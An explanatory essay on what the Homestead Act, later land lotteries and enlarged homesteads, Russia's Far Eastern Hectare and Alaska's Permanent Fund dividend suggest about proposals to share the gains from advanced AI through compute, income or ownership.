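# What mass land grants and resource dividends teach about distributing the gains from advanced AI

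## The programs compared, and why they are cited in debates about AI

Governments have often given land, company shares or money from natural resources to large numbers of people. The best-known case is the United States Homestead Act of 1862, which let settlers obtain a farm from the federal government for little more than the cost of the paperwork. Other cases include the land reforms of Asia and Latin America, a Russian program that offers citizens a hectare in the country's Far East, and Alaska's yearly payment to its residents from a fund built on mineral revenue. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to cite these programs as models. They expect AI to produce a lot of wealth, worry that only a few people will own it, and are looking for ways to share it that governments have already tried.

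The older programs differed widely in their rules and results. In *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, an economic study of the Homestead Act, Mattheis and Raz (2021) point out that any land policy combines decisions about who gets land, how much, at what price and on which terms. Any of these decisions could account for a good or bad outcome, so someone who wants to borrow from a program has to consider them separately first.

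### The Homestead Act

President Abraham Lincoln signed the Homestead Act on May 20, 1862. It offered 160 acres (about 65 hectares) of surveyed public land to citizens and to immigrants who had declared that they meant to become citizens. Applicants had to be over 21 or the head of a family, and must never have taken up arms against the United States.

Bradsher describes the steps for claiming land in *How the West Was Settled*, an article for the National Archives. The claimant paid a ten-dollar filing fee and a small sum to the land office's representative, and then had six months to move onto the land. The claimant had to live there continuously for five years, with absences of no more than six months in any year, and in that time build a dwelling and cultivate part of the plot. The claimant then had to show the land office that these conditions had been met, which was called "proving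 up". This involved publishing a notice, supplying affidavits and paying another six dollars. In return the claimant received a patent, the document that transferred full ownership from the government. If the claimant left early, the plot went back to the government.

Accounts differ on how much land the settler had to farm. Edwards (2024), in *Great Plains Homesteaders*, puts the minimum at ten acres, while Bradsher writes that the law set no amount and required only enough cultivation to show good faith. A settler could get title sooner by "commuting" the claim, which meant buying the land after six months' residence for $1.25 an acre, or $200 for the full 160 acres. That price is a useful measure of what the government was giving away, since a settler with $200 could often have bought similar public land without waiting.

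Under these rules the government transferred about 270 million acres in 30 states, a tenth of the country's land. Claims peaked in 1913, half a century after the first one, according to *Homesteading by the Numbers*, a National Park Service fact sheet (Arrington 2007). Congress ended homesteading in 1976 everywhere except Alaska, where it continued for another ten years.

### Counting claims and patents

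The number of people who took part is hard to establish because the literature uses the same figure, 1.6 million, in two ways. *Did Improving the Lot Improve the Lots of the People?* (Smith, Alston and colleagues, 2024) uses it for applications, and the Bureau of Land Management's *History of Alaska Homesteading* (2023) uses it for the people whom the Act enabled to claim land. Edwards uses it for the number who succeeded, out of nearly three million who tried, and the Center for Great Plains Studies at the University of Nebraska uses it for the number who obtained title.

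Edwards and the Center are right that 1.6 million is the number of successful claims rather than applications. An appendix table, *Homesteads, Preemptions, and Commutations*, gives the Bureau of Land Management's 1962 count of final entries, which record that a claimant has met the conditions for a patent. The state counts range from 151,600 in Montana to 30 in Indiana. The total is 1,622,107 final entries covering 270.2 million acres, an average of 166 acres each, which is close to the standard plot. If 1.6 million were the number of applications and about half had failed, the average patent would have covered more than 300 acres. Congress allowed larger claims in dry country from 1909 onward, but not on a scale that would produce such an average.

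The best figure for homestead claims is about three million. Williams (2000), in *The Homestead Act*, compiled it from 76 years of federal land records, and it agrees with Edwards. Williams counts somewhat fewer titles, almost 1.5 million, but leaves out commuted claims, which may explain most of the difference. Bradsher and Arrington both give an approximate figure of four million claims, which fits poorly with the compiled records.

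About three million claims led to about 1.6 million patents, a completion rate a little above one half. Fewer people than that received land, because some settlers got more than one patent. Bradsher thinks that only about 800,000 individuals ever got one, though the same passage puts the number of patents at "at least a million", well under the official count. Not all of the uncompleted claims were honest failures. Williams, drawing on the historian Robbins, attributes much of the gap between claims and patents to "dummy filings", in which a company hired people to claim farmland, stripped the timber or minerals and never completed the claim. Settlers who failed on one plot could also file on another, and each attempt added to the total number of claims.

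### Land reform, the Far Eastern Hectare and Alaska's dividend

Under the Homestead Act, the government granted land to which it already held legal title, however it had acquired that title. From 1887 Congress combined such grants with a very different policy, allotment, under which it divided Native American reservations into individual farms and opened the remaining land to settlers.

Land reform transfers land, or rights in it, to the people who farm it, often from a private owner. A tenant family may become the owner of a field it has worked for decades. The family then does not have to move and needs few new skills, but the landlord loses the land. Mattheis and Raz note that designs have varied widely between countries and that there is little evidence on which designs work better.

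The Far Eastern Hectare is the modern program most like the Homestead Act. Russia created it with Federal Law 119-FZ of 2016, which Ecolex's *Federal Law No. 119-FZ* (2016) summarizes. A Russian citizen can receive up to one hectare of public land in the Far Eastern Federal District for free under a five-year contract. When the contract ends, the holder may lease the plot or become its owner, usually without payment, unless the authorities have grounds to refuse. The Homestead Act had the same five-year waiting period, but the Russian plot is about one sixty-fifth of the size.

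Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from part of the earnings of the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The state constitution requires at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties and similar receipts to go into the fund, and the state may invest the principal but not spend it. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), which manages the fund, put its value at $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026 in *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The 2026 dividend was $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, and a notice from the governor's office, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), put the number of recipients at nearly 600,000. Residents can use the money as they choose. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, reports an Anchorage financial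 adviser's suggestion to use a third for spending, a third for saving and a third for splurging.

| Program | What people receive | Who receives it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homestead Act, 1862 | 160 acres of public land | Citizens and intending citizens, if heads of family or over 21 | Small fees, a dwelling, five years of residence and cultivation, then full ownership |
| Land reform | Farmland, or stronger rights in it | People who farm the land | Differ by country |
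| Far Eastern Hectare, 2016 | Up to one hectare of public land | Russian citizens | Five years' free use under contract, then lease or ownership |
| Alaska's dividend | Cash, $1,200 in 2026 with energy relief | Residents who apply | No conditions on use; the legislature set the 2026 amount |

### From eligibility to gain

The number of people who sign up for a program is a poor test of its success, though politicians tend to judge by it. Signing up is an early step. A person must be eligible, make a claim, complete whatever the program requires, keep the asset afterwards, and end up better off than they would have been without the program, and people drop out at every step.

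Edwards describes two homesteading attempts that failed at different stages. Solomon Butcher filed a claim in Nebraska in 1888 and quit after two weeks because of the heat, dirt and bugs. His attempt counts only as a claim. Thor and Gjertru Birkelo left Norway in 1904 for a homestead in North Dakota and borrowed to buy horses, a plow and cows. In 1908 they took out a $600 mortgage and used $200 of it to commute the claim, which gave them ownership of the farm. The land office could record this as a success, but their debts kept growing, and the mortgage company foreclosed in 1924.

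Some invented numbers make the general point. Suppose a government offers plots to 1,000,000 people and 800,000 of them claim one. Uptake, the share of eligible people who claim, is 80 percent, and the minister responsible will call the program a triumph. Half of the claimants give up before they receive title, which leaves 400,000 owners. Half of the owners lose their plots over the next ten years, which leaves 200,000. Of these, 80,000 are better off than they would have been had they stayed at home. The calculation is a simple product:

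share who gain = uptake × completion rate × share who keep the asset × share of keepers who gain

In this example, that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 percent of the people eligible. If only 30 percent claimed in a second program, but 90 percent of claimants completed, 90 percent of those kept the asset and 80 percent of the keepers gained, it would benefit about 194,000 people, more than twice as many.

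The formula is a simplification. An owner who sells at a good price no longer has the land but may still have done very well, so a voluntary sale should not count against a program in the way a foreclosure does. The size of the gain matters as well as the number of people who receive one. Some programs also lack one of the steps. Alaskans have to apply for their dividend, but they have no five-year requirement to meet and no farm to lose. Their risk is that the legislature votes for a smaller check.

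### What people propose to distribute from AI

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI would distribute compute, income, or ownership. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that trains and runs AI models. Universal basic compute would give everyone an equal entitlement to some of it. Compute is the most like a homestead of the three, because computing time is worth little to a person who has nothing to run on it, just as 160 acres of prairie were worth little to someone without a plow. If the holder can sell the allowance, it becomes closer to cash. Income means regular payments financed from AI profits or from taxes on them, and Alaska's dividend is the obvious comparison. Ownership means shares in AI companies or in a fund that holds them, and its extension to everybody is often called universal basic capital. An owner has a legal claim on future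 profits, while a person who only receives payments depends on each new decision to pay. In practice the categories overlap, because a public fund can own shares on everyone's behalf and pay out the returns as income.

The fullest appeal to the Homestead Act comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, published ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, Navin Girishankar calls for an "AI Homestead" policy. He begins with Lincoln's 1859 speech in Wisconsin, which described a penniless beginner who works for wages, saves, buys land or tools and then works independently. Girishankar thinks AI could interrupt this progress midway for the roughly 20 million Americans in the office, administrative and business jobs most exposed to automation. If those workers lose their wages for long, they also spend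 their savings, withdraw money from retirement accounts and put off buying homes. Income support would cover only part of that loss, so he calls for access to productive assets before the gains become concentrated among a few owners. According to the essay, five companies already control about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Girishankar's proposals include a "compute commons", a share of data center capacity reserved for local use.

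In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont released the text of a bill for a federal sovereign wealth fund that would hold half of the major AI companies. The fund would pay dividends and put money into housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders responds to the charge that the idea is novel by saying that more than 100 such funds exist, "from Norway to Alaska". Cameron's critical essay *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) quotes the line and grants that it is true, but objects that AI companies are too unlike the industries that finance those funds for the comparison to work.

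These arguments rely on analogy, and they can be wrong about the precedent as well as about AI. The Homestead Act, for example, may not have done what its admirers believe. Girishankar credits it with opening the frontier's wealth to ordinary people, but Smith and colleagues found little direct evidence on whether homesteaders were upwardly mobile. In their early results from Colorado, settlers who earned title to their land by homesteading moved up less than settlers who had paid cash. Smith and colleagues warn that they have not yet compared homesteaders with people who got no land, which is the comparison that would matter most for a grant to the poor.

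The land grants and Alaska's fund also differ from AI in who owns the assets. Lincoln's government gave away land it held title to, and Alaska saves royalties that belong to the state, but AI companies and their data centers belong mostly to private shareholders. A bill that moves half of those companies into public hands therefore has something in common with land reform, where the first question is what happens to the existing owners. Alaska's experience offers little guidance on that.

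## Who could claim, and how claims were rationed

The Homestead Act had open eligibility rules by the standards of 1862. According to Williams, it had no means test, so rich and poor applicants had the same right to a plot. A woman could claim land if she headed a household. According to Nebraska Studies, a history site, this included single women and single mothers, decades before the suffrage movement won the vote, and widows of Union soldiers could gain title to their land sooner than other claimants.

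The rules still shut out large groups. A married woman could rarely claim, because the law did not count her as the head of the household. *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship?* (Poulos, 2023) mentions several women who won plots in an Oklahoma land lottery and reportedly had to forfeit them because they married soon afterward. The rule against having taken up arms excluded Confederate soldiers. Black Americans did not qualify as citizens until the Civil Rights Act of 1866, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In decades after Civil War, promise of West lured Black homesteaders*. Chinese immigrants could not claim as intending citizens, because federal law barred them from becoming citizens until 1943.

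### The Southern Homestead Act of 1866

About four million people came out of slavery at the end of the Civil War, nearly all of them without land. George Julian, a congressman and former abolitionist, wanted to give them 40-acre farms carved from the estates of planters who had joined the rebellion. Congress passed two confiscation laws during the war, but they had little effect, so Julian and his allies turned to land the federal government already held in the South. On June 21, 1866, Congress placed all public land in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi, about 46 million acres, under the homestead law. For the next ten years, only homesteaders could claim it. The limit was 80 acres per claim for the first two years and 160 after that.

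The historian Paul Gates, in *History of Public Land Law Development* (1968), doubts that most of the bill's supporters shared Julian's aims. The supporters included 17 of the 19 representatives from the main lumber states, and Gates thinks the bill had more to do with punishing the South than with land reform.

Until January 1, 1867, only people who had stayed loyal to the Union could claim land, which gave freed people about six months' head start over former Confederates. Many could not use it because, according to an explainer on the history site Bunk, labor contracts bound them to their employers until that same day, and workers who left early risked being put on a chain gang.

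Gates reports 68,607 claims in the five states between 1866 and 1876. By 1881 settlers had completed 21,609 of them, or 31 percent. The completion rate ranged from 22 percent in Mississippi to 41 percent in Arkansas, and Gates found higher rates in every other state. Williams puts the number of patents higher, at no more than 27,800.

Few of these patents went to the people Julian had in mind. Williams estimates 5,440, or about one for every 735 people freed. The estimate applies figures from a sample of Mississippi claims to all five states. In that sample, 23 percent of claimants were Black, and 35 percent of those succeeded. The estimate may be too high, since Williams also cites the historian Magdol, who found that only 4,000 Black Americans filed claims. At the Mississippi success rate, they would have obtained about 1,400 patents.

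The main problem was the quality of the land. For decades anyone with money had been able to buy public land in the South, with unwanted tracts selling for as little as 12.5 cents an acre, and buyers had already taken the soil fit for cotton and sugarcane. Gates calls the remainder "refuse lands". The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Southern Homestead Act* reports that William Granger, a surveyor who helped groups of settlers file claims in Arkansas, judged 40 to 70 percent of the land on offer there too poor to farm. Clearing pine forest or draining swamp took money that freed people did not have, and even an ordinary farm cost $600 to $1,000 to set up. Some of the uncompleted claims were also dummy filings for timber.

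Black settlers who did file often had more success than white ones. Canaday, Reback and Stowe (2015), in *Race and Local Knowledge*, traced 1,600 claimants in Louisiana and found that 47 percent of Black claims succeeded, against 34 percent of white claims. Excluding likely timber frauds, nearly all filed by white claimants, removes about half of that gap. Local Black claimants were more likely to get title than those from farther away, while distance made no meaningful difference for white claimants. Canaday and colleagues suggest that local knowledge, family networks and white hostility to Black newcomers may explain this. Arkansas fits the pattern, since it attracted Black settlers from other states, including 72 families from Georgia in 1867, and Black claimants there completed only about 250 of roughly 1,000 claims.

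Black homesteaders could succeed under rules like these. On the Great Plains, where the terms were much the same and the Black population was far smaller than in the South, they gained title to 650,000 acres, according to the National Archives' *The First Migrants* (2024). That is enough for about 4,000 standard plots. In the South, Congress opened eligibility to people who had never had it, but only after other buyers had taken the good land.

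### Racing for land

When two eligible people wanted the same plot under the Homestead Act, the land office gave it to whoever registered first (Allen and Leonard, *Late Homesteading*, 2024). In central Oklahoma the government made this a race. At noon on April 22, 1889, a gunshot sent people rushing in on horses and wagons to stake 160-acre plots on land that the Creek and Seminole nations had ceded after the Civil War. Some people, nicknamed "Sooners", had slipped in the night before and hidden in the grass.

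Economists object to races because the contestants use up part of the prize. Suppose a plot is worth V dollars to whoever gets it, and n people who are equally good at racing compete for it. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. The chance is therefore worth V/n, and each person will spend up to that much on a faster horse, the journey and time away from work. If they all do so, their total spending is

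n × V/n = V

With ten contestants and a plot worth $500, each will spend up to $50 (V/n). If they all spend that much, the winner gains $450 and the nine losers lose $50 each, so the group as a whole gains nothing. If each spends only $20, they waste $200 and each can expect to gain $30. But that expected gain attracts more contestants, and once 25 people are spending $20 each, they again spend the plot's full value.

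Settlers can also waste a plot's value by coming too soon. Suppose a plot will be worth $500 to a farmer who starts in 1890, when a railroad arrives, but farming it before then loses $50 a year. A buyer at an auction would leave it empty until 1890. Under a first-come rule, a settler who arrives in 1889 beats everyone who waits, and still gains $450. Another can beat that settler by arriving in 1888, for a gain of $400. Competition pushes the arrival date back to 1880, at which point the early losses add up to the full $500 (ignoring interest). Only one settler loses money, but the total waste is as large as in the horse race.

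In both examples the waste is total because the contestants are identical. A settler who lives nearby and loses only $20 a year by starting early can arrive slightly before 1880, beat the others at a cost of a little over $200, and keep nearly $300. Real homesteading had such winners. Williams notes that farmers already living in the West benefited most from the Act because they knew the terrain and claimed the best plots nearby.

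*Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) tested the theory on more than 73,000 claims from five land runs and one lottery. People raced faster for better land and where racing was easier, as one would expect if racing used up the land's value. The total waste was probably smaller than legend suggests. Newspapers described enormous crowds and many disappointed families, but land records point to far fewer people. When the government opened the Cheyenne and Arapaho lands in 1892, about 25,000 people took part, and between 2 million and 2.8 million of the 3.5 million acres went unclaimed, depending on the account. With that much land left over, people had a reason to race only for the best plots.

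### What the government gained from early settlement

An auction avoids this kind of waste because the winner's money goes to the seller instead of being spent on faster horses. The government knew how to run one. In 1906 it sold the Big Pasture, a stretch of prairie in southwestern Oklahoma, by sealed bids. So why did it give so much land to whoever came first?

Allen (2019), in *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire*, argues that the government wanted people to come early. In 1862 its hold on the West was weak, and the Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all threatened it. Settlers had to live on their plots, so they occupied the territory on the government's behalf. Once enough of them had arrived, ownership was secure and the government could sell the remaining land for cash. On this view, the government accepted the value lost in the rush in order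 to secure sovereignty over the West.

Some of the history fits the sovereignty explanation. Allen and Leonard's *Late Homesteading* (2021), a draft of their later article, reports that before 1900 homesteading came first and cash sales followed, in about four waves. Officials also cared a great deal about having an "actual settler" on the land, and forgave squatters who had ignored the procedure. But the order also has a simpler explanation. Public land had a minimum price of $1.25 an acre, so few people would buy it until it was worth that much, and settlement could raise its value past that point whether or not officials had sovereignty in mind.

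The dates are a harder problem for the theory. Allen and Leonard count 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states, and 63 percent of them date from after 1895, when nobody was still contesting the West by force. They reply that the government still faced a threat from lawsuits, which it might lose because it had taken land from Native nations on doubtful legal authority. Once farmers lived there, in their account, a tribe that won its case could expect compensation but not the land. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard 2026) argues more broadly that homesteading established American sovereignty without military force. That goes too far, since their earlier article lists military conflict among the things that had devastated the tribes by 1890.

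If Allen is right, the waste benefited the government, while settlers bore the burden of arriving too early and Native nations lost the land. The defense also works only for a government that needs people to occupy territory. If a government released free computing time each morning on a first-come basis, it would also set off a race, probably between automated scripts, but it would gain no territory.

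### The 1901 lottery

In 1901 the government opened about two million acres of Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita country in southwestern Oklahoma, this time by a lottery, which Poulos describes. Heads of household aged 21 or over could register if they did not already own more than 160 acres, but they had to register in person at El Reno or Lawton. About 170,000 people registered for 13,000 plots. At least 10,000 of them were women, most of whom used a separate booth at El Reno. Officials filled two large hoppers, one for each district, with envelopes that held each person's name, birth date and physical description. They drew 6,500 envelopes from each hopper and numbered them as they came out. The winners then had 60 days to choose plots, in the order of their numbers.

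A winner's number was therefore a place in a queue, and a low number could be worth a lot. Newspapers valued the best plots around Lawton at $20,000 to $40,000. Using estimates from Bohanon and Coelho's *The Costs of Free Land* (1998), Poulos values the average plot at $496, roughly a year's income in Oklahoma. The chance of winning was 7.7 percent, so a registration was worth about $38 on average.

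A lottery removes the reason to race, since nobody can improve the odds by spending more, but entering still costs money. If the trip to register cost each person $10 in fares and lost wages (an invented figure), 170,000 people would have spent $1.7 million, about a quarter of the $6.4 million or so that the land was worth. Registration by mail would have saved most of that.

A lottery also gives out land regardless of who can farm it. If a plot is worth $500 to an experienced farmer and $200 to a clerk, and half of the entrants are clerks, a lottery produces $350 of value on average. If one farmer and several clerks instead race to arrive early, the farmer wins but has to spend about $200 to beat them, which leaves $300. A race among several equally good farmers might leave nothing. If lottery winners could resell, a clerk could sell to a farmer and the plot would produce close to $500.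 But the winners in 1901 had to homestead their plots before they owned them.

Poulos used the draw to study whether winners who got better land went on to acquire more. Winners with low draw numbers received more wealth, so they should have found it easier to afford further land. Poulos searched federal land records from the following decade for exact matches to the names of 13,837 winners. About 12 percent had bought public land and 7 percent had completed a homestead. Exact matching misses anyone whose name the clerks wrote differently, so these figures are not completion rates for the lottery. Poulos then estimated how each outcome changed with the draw number, adjusting for where the winners lived and registered.

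Moving a man from 25th to 1,025th place in the queue lowered his estimated chance of buying land by only 0.002 percentage points. The chance rose again among winners with numbers above about 6,000, perhaps because they turned down the poor plots that were left and bought land from the government instead. A man's draw number had little effect on whether he completed a homestead, and Poulos detected no effect on whether he owned a farm or a home in 1910.

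Poulos also found that, after the adjustments, women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than men to buy land, but men were more likely to own a farm or a home in 1910. The 1910 result deserves little weight because women made up half a percent of the 397 winners in the sample, or about two people.

These comparisons are all between winners who drew better and worse numbers, so they cannot show what a plot did for someone who would otherwise have had none. That requires comparing winners with losers, as Georgia's 1832 land lottery allows. Poulos also did not measure how well the winners farmed, so the harm from giving land to people who farm badly remains theoretical here.

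### Enrolling everyone

If the government had shared the land among all 170,000 people who registered, each would have received about 12 acres. The average farm in the region covered 213 acres, and few people could have made a living from 12. Land programs need a way to choose between claimants partly because a farm loses most of its usefulness when it is cut into small pieces. Money can be divided without that loss. If the government had sold the land at its estimated value and split the proceeds, each person would have received about $38, the same as the average value of a lottery entry but without the gamble. Alaska's dividend works this way, and so would a dividend from a public fund of AI shares.

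When everyone receives a share, people don't have to compete for one, but someone still has to decide who qualifies. Before the government could allot reservation land to individual Native Americans, it had to draw up rolls of tribal members, and a person missing from the roll had no claim. Alaska has to define who counts as a resident for its dividend. Russia let people who already lived in Yakutia choose land there before others could. A national AI dividend would need rules on children, citizens who live abroad, and foreigners who work and pay taxes in the country. Each added group would make everyone else's payment smaller.

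The administrators then have to check that each recipient exists and claims only once. Timber companies easily found people to lend their names to false homestead claims, and a false claimant in a dividend program can collect every year. But strict checks may also deny payment to eligible people who lack papers or a fixed address. Automatic enrollment from tax or birth records would spare people from applying, but it would miss anyone missing from those records, and the poorest people are often the hardest to find there.

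## How large each grant was

The Homestead Act offered nearly everyone the same 160 acres, but the amount of land a family needed to make a living from farming varied widely across the country.

Suppose a family needs $300 a year for food, clothing and fuel, and another $200 to keep horses, a plow and a well. The $200 is a fixed cost, which the family pays whether it farms 50 acres or 150. It can stay only if the plot earns at least $500 a year, so

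smallest workable plot = (living costs + fixed costs) ÷ net output per acre

Net output is the value of the crops or livestock minus seed and other costs that rise with acreage. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of land.

| Land | Net output per acre | Income from 160 acres | Smallest workable plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet farming county | $5.00 | $800 | 100 acres |
| Dry farming county | $1.50 | $240 | 333 acres |
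| Dry pasture | $0.20 | $32 | 2,500 acres |

In the wet county the family has $300 left over. In the dry county it falls $260 short every year and eventually has to leave. If the government doubled the dry plot to 320 acres, the family would earn $480 and still fail, but more slowly. A 400-acre farm earns $600 in an ordinary year but would earn $300 in a drought that halved the crop. A family without savings therefore needs more land than the table suggests.

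The threshold also depends on how people use the land and how many share it. Russia's one-hectare grant is too small for a grain farm but large enough for a house, and a Native allotment that supported one family could not support several heirs.

People could sell the land once they had title to it, so they had a reason to claim plots that were too small to live on. A rise in claims after Congress enlarged the homestead is therefore weak evidence that the new size was big enough.

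### Powell's proposal and the larger homesteads

John Wesley Powell, who led the federal survey of the Rocky Mountain region, took this problem to Congress in 1878. His *Report on the Lands of the Arid Region of the United States* included two draft bills, one for land that settlers could irrigate and one for land good only for pasture. He wanted pasture homesteads to cover 2,560 acres, 16 times the standard plot, so that cattle would have enough grass. Critics thought this would favor rich ranchers and investors over ordinary settlers, and Congress never adopted the plan. By the table's figures, 2,560 acres of dry pasture would earn $512 a year, less than the $800 from 160 acres in the wet county.

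In 1904, the Kinkaid Act raised the limit on homesteads to 640 acres in the western two-thirds of Nebraska, except on land suitable for irrigation. Claimants had to live there for five years and make improvements worth $1.25 an acre, and they could not get title early by buying the land. An earlier bill would have allowed 1,280 acres. According to *History of Public Land Law Development*, Congress paid little attention to whether a family could make a living by grazing livestock on 640 acres.

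*Dry Farming and Stock Raising Homesteads, 1904-1934*, a chapter of the same book, reports that claims in Nebraska rose from 3,345 in 1903 to 10,736 in 1905. Some were fraudulent. Ranchers hired soldiers' widows and residents of an old soldiers' home to file claims, and promised them between $150 and $1,000 each once they had title. A judge sentenced one millionaire cattleman to a year in jail for his part.

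Between 1904 and 1926, settlers in Nebraska filed 50,413 homestead claims and completed 31,103, or 62 percent. That is somewhat better than the national rate, though the figures don't separate Kinkaid claims from ordinary ones. But most of the new owners couldn't afford to stock a ranch, so they planted grain in sandy soil, and it soon failed. Others sold to ranchers for $1,000 to $5,000 per homestead, according to a Nebraska writer quoted in *History of Public Land Law Development*.

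*Dry Farming and Stock Raising Homesteads, 1904-1934* estimates that it took about nine Kinkaid homesteads to make one ranch that survived until 1960. Settlers in 1904 may have needed less land, since machinery later made larger operations practical. But 47 ranches that an agricultural economist studied in 1928 already averaged 6,681 acres, so even Powell's plots might have been too small there. The act was a poor way to create small ranches, but it helped settlers who sold their almost free land at a good price and ranchers who could now buy the land legally.

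The Enlarged Homestead Act of 1909 let settlers claim 320 acres of land that could not be irrigated in several western states and territories. From the third year, claimants had to cultivate a quarter of the plot. Few people had wanted 160 acres in dry Montana, according to the Digital Public Library of America's *Homestead Act*, and the 1909 law brought the state its greatest influx of homesteaders. Nearly 32 million acres there passed into private hands. The University of Montana also attributes the influx to promotional campaigns and a 1912 law that cut the required residence from five years to three. The Environment & Society Portal's *Introduction* notes that small farms replaced the grassland in northeastern Montana only briefly.

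The Stock-Raising Homestead Act of 1916 extended 640-acre plots to grazing land across the West. In the first six months people applied for almost 24 million acres, but officials could not accept any claims until they had classified the land, and Congress had not funded that work. Once officials could accept claims, the number rose from 734 in 1918 to 25,653 in 1921, according to *History of Public Land Law Development*. The average claim in 1921 was only about 400 acres, probably because earlier homesteaders could use the act to bring their existing plots up to 640.

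Many of the new claimants kept their land just long enough to get title and then sold it to a rancher. Edward Taylor, the Colorado congressman who had steered the law through the House, came to regret it and later sponsored the Grazing Act of 1934, which in effect reversed it.

### Small farms and the Dust Bowl

The Great Plains were in drought from 1930 through 1940. Winds stripped the dry, plowed soil and piled sand in drifts up to 40 feet high. A federal survey in 1934 found wind damage on 65 percent of the region's land. Similar droughts in the 1950s and 1970s caused much less erosion, and Hansen and Libecap (2003) argue in *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s* that farm size helps explain the difference. Most experts in the 1930s recommended about 1,280 acres for a farm on the Plains, but two-thirds of farms there had fewer than 500. Hansen and Libecap attribute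 these small farms largely to the Homestead Act.

Farmers could protect their soil with strip fallow, leaving bands of land unplanted between the crops, usually with wheat stubble standing to slow the wind. Officials advised them to leave a third to a half of their cropland fallow. A farmer who did this gave up a harvest on that land, while part of the benefit went to neighbors downwind.

Suppose fallowing an acre costs $3 in lost crops and prevents $5 of damage, $2 on the farmer's own land and $3 on the neighbor's. The farmer would lose $1, but someone who owned both farms would gain $2. The owner of a large farm therefore has more reason to fallow, because more of the land it protects is their own. A small farmer who can barely feed a family from the whole plot also has less land to spare. And each farmer who leaves soil bare makes fallowing less worthwhile for the neighbors, because the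 blowing sand buries their protective strips.

The evidence fits this account, though not perfectly. In a 1936 survey of 263 farms in North Dakota, those with 240 acres or less left 9 percent of their cropland fallow, while those above 880 acres left about 20 percent. In between, farms of 241 to 400 acres left 15 percent fallow, more than the 11 percent left by farms of 561 to 880 acres.

Hansen and Libecap also used the farm census for the Plains counties with the most cropland. They estimate that in 1935 a county whose farms averaged 512 acres left 14 percent of its cropland fallow, while one whose farms averaged 758 acres left 24 percent. Fallow was less common where farm sizes varied more, as one would expect if small farms discouraged their larger neighbors from leaving land fallow. When Hansen and Libecap followed the same counties from 1930 to 1964, larger farms were still associated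 with more fallow, but less than half as strongly as in the 1935 comparison.

To connect farming practices to erosion, they scored each county from 0 to 3 using government maps from 1934, and adjusted for rainfall, wind speed and sandy soil. They estimated a 26 percent chance of severe erosion in a county with an average share of its land under cultivation, and a 58 percent chance if all of it was cultivated. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the calculation does not include farm size. The fallow figures include idle land until 1945, so some of the apparent conservation on large farms may have been unused land.

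Larger homesteads alone would not have solved the problem, because controlling erosion required farmers to act together across 50,000 to 500,000 acres or more, far beyond the size of any efficient farm. The government first tried to persuade farmers to volunteer in demonstration areas. Those who cooperated used fallow or strip cropping on 25 percent of their cultivated land, compared with 14 percent for those who did not. In one area of the Texas Panhandle, cooperating farms averaged 629 acres and the others 418. From 1937, soil conservation districts could subsidize the work and force farmers to comply. Farms were also getting larger in these decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from the districts.

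Combining the original plots into larger farms took a long time. In *U.S. Land Policy, Property Rights, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s*, Libecap and Hansen (2001) blame the delay on the high cost of reorganizing ownership and, in part, on local politicians who wanted to keep the dense population that homesteading had brought.

### Large holdings on railroad land

Larger grants carry a different risk, that a few owners will end up with most of the land and use it badly. American railroad policy created a good test of this. From 1850, the federal and state governments paid railroad companies partly in land. Surveyors had already divided the country into numbered square-mile sections, and the companies received only the odd-numbered ones so that the governments would not give away all the land near the tracks. The companies sold this land in parcels of any size, typically to wealthy buyers.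 Homesteaders settled most of the even-numbered sections, where the standard plot was a quarter of a section, so large and small holdings formed a checkerboard.

Cory Smith's *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (2024) compares the odd and even sections. In most studies of homesteading, differences in the land or the settlers could explain the results. Hauck raises this problem about comparisons between whole counties in *Individual Level and Farm Level Homesteading Characteristics*. The checkerboard largely avoids differences in the land, because a section's number had nothing to do with its quality. Smith found almost no difference between odd and even sections in soil, slope, streams or distance from the railroad, but their ownership differed. In Lincoln County, Nebraska, 47 percent of odd sections initially belonged to holdings of more than 640 acres,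 against 7 percent of even sections.

Smith's main sample covers about 132,000 sections in Florida, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, Oregon and Wyoming. In 2017, about 150 years after the policy began, the railroad (odd-numbered) sections were worth 4.5 percent less than the homestead sections and had 23 percent less fixed capital, such as barns and irrigation systems. The gaps were larger earlier. In 1912, odd sections in Morrill County, Nebraska, were 24 percentage points less likely to contain any land improved for crops, though this comparison covers only 101 sections. In 1940, odd sections in a much larger Nebraska sample had about 25 percent fewer farm homes.

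Smith thinks the main cause was tenant farming. Large owners often rented out their land in return for a share of the crop, which weakens the tenant's incentive to invest. If $10 spent on drainage raises the harvest by $16, a farmer who owns the land gains $6. A tenant who pays for the drainage but keeps only half the crop gets $8 back and loses $2.

Kansas records from 1940 show that tenants were 10 percentage points more common on odd sections. The loss in land value was greatest in counties where tenants usually paid rent in crops, and small or absent where they usually paid cash. Smith found that large ownership had little effect on the poorest fifth of soils, probably because a family could not have lived by intensively farming 160 acres there.

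Homesteaders had to live on their land and railroad buyers did not, so the comparison combines the effect of grant size with the effect of having a resident owner. Large grants with a residence requirement might have done better than the railroad land.

Sales slowly reduced the difference in ownership. In Banner County, Nebraska, holdings on odd sections were at one point 2.2 times as large as those on even sections. By 1947, after 65 years of sales, the ratio had fallen to 1.1, mostly because small properties merged into larger ones. Few large estates broke up.

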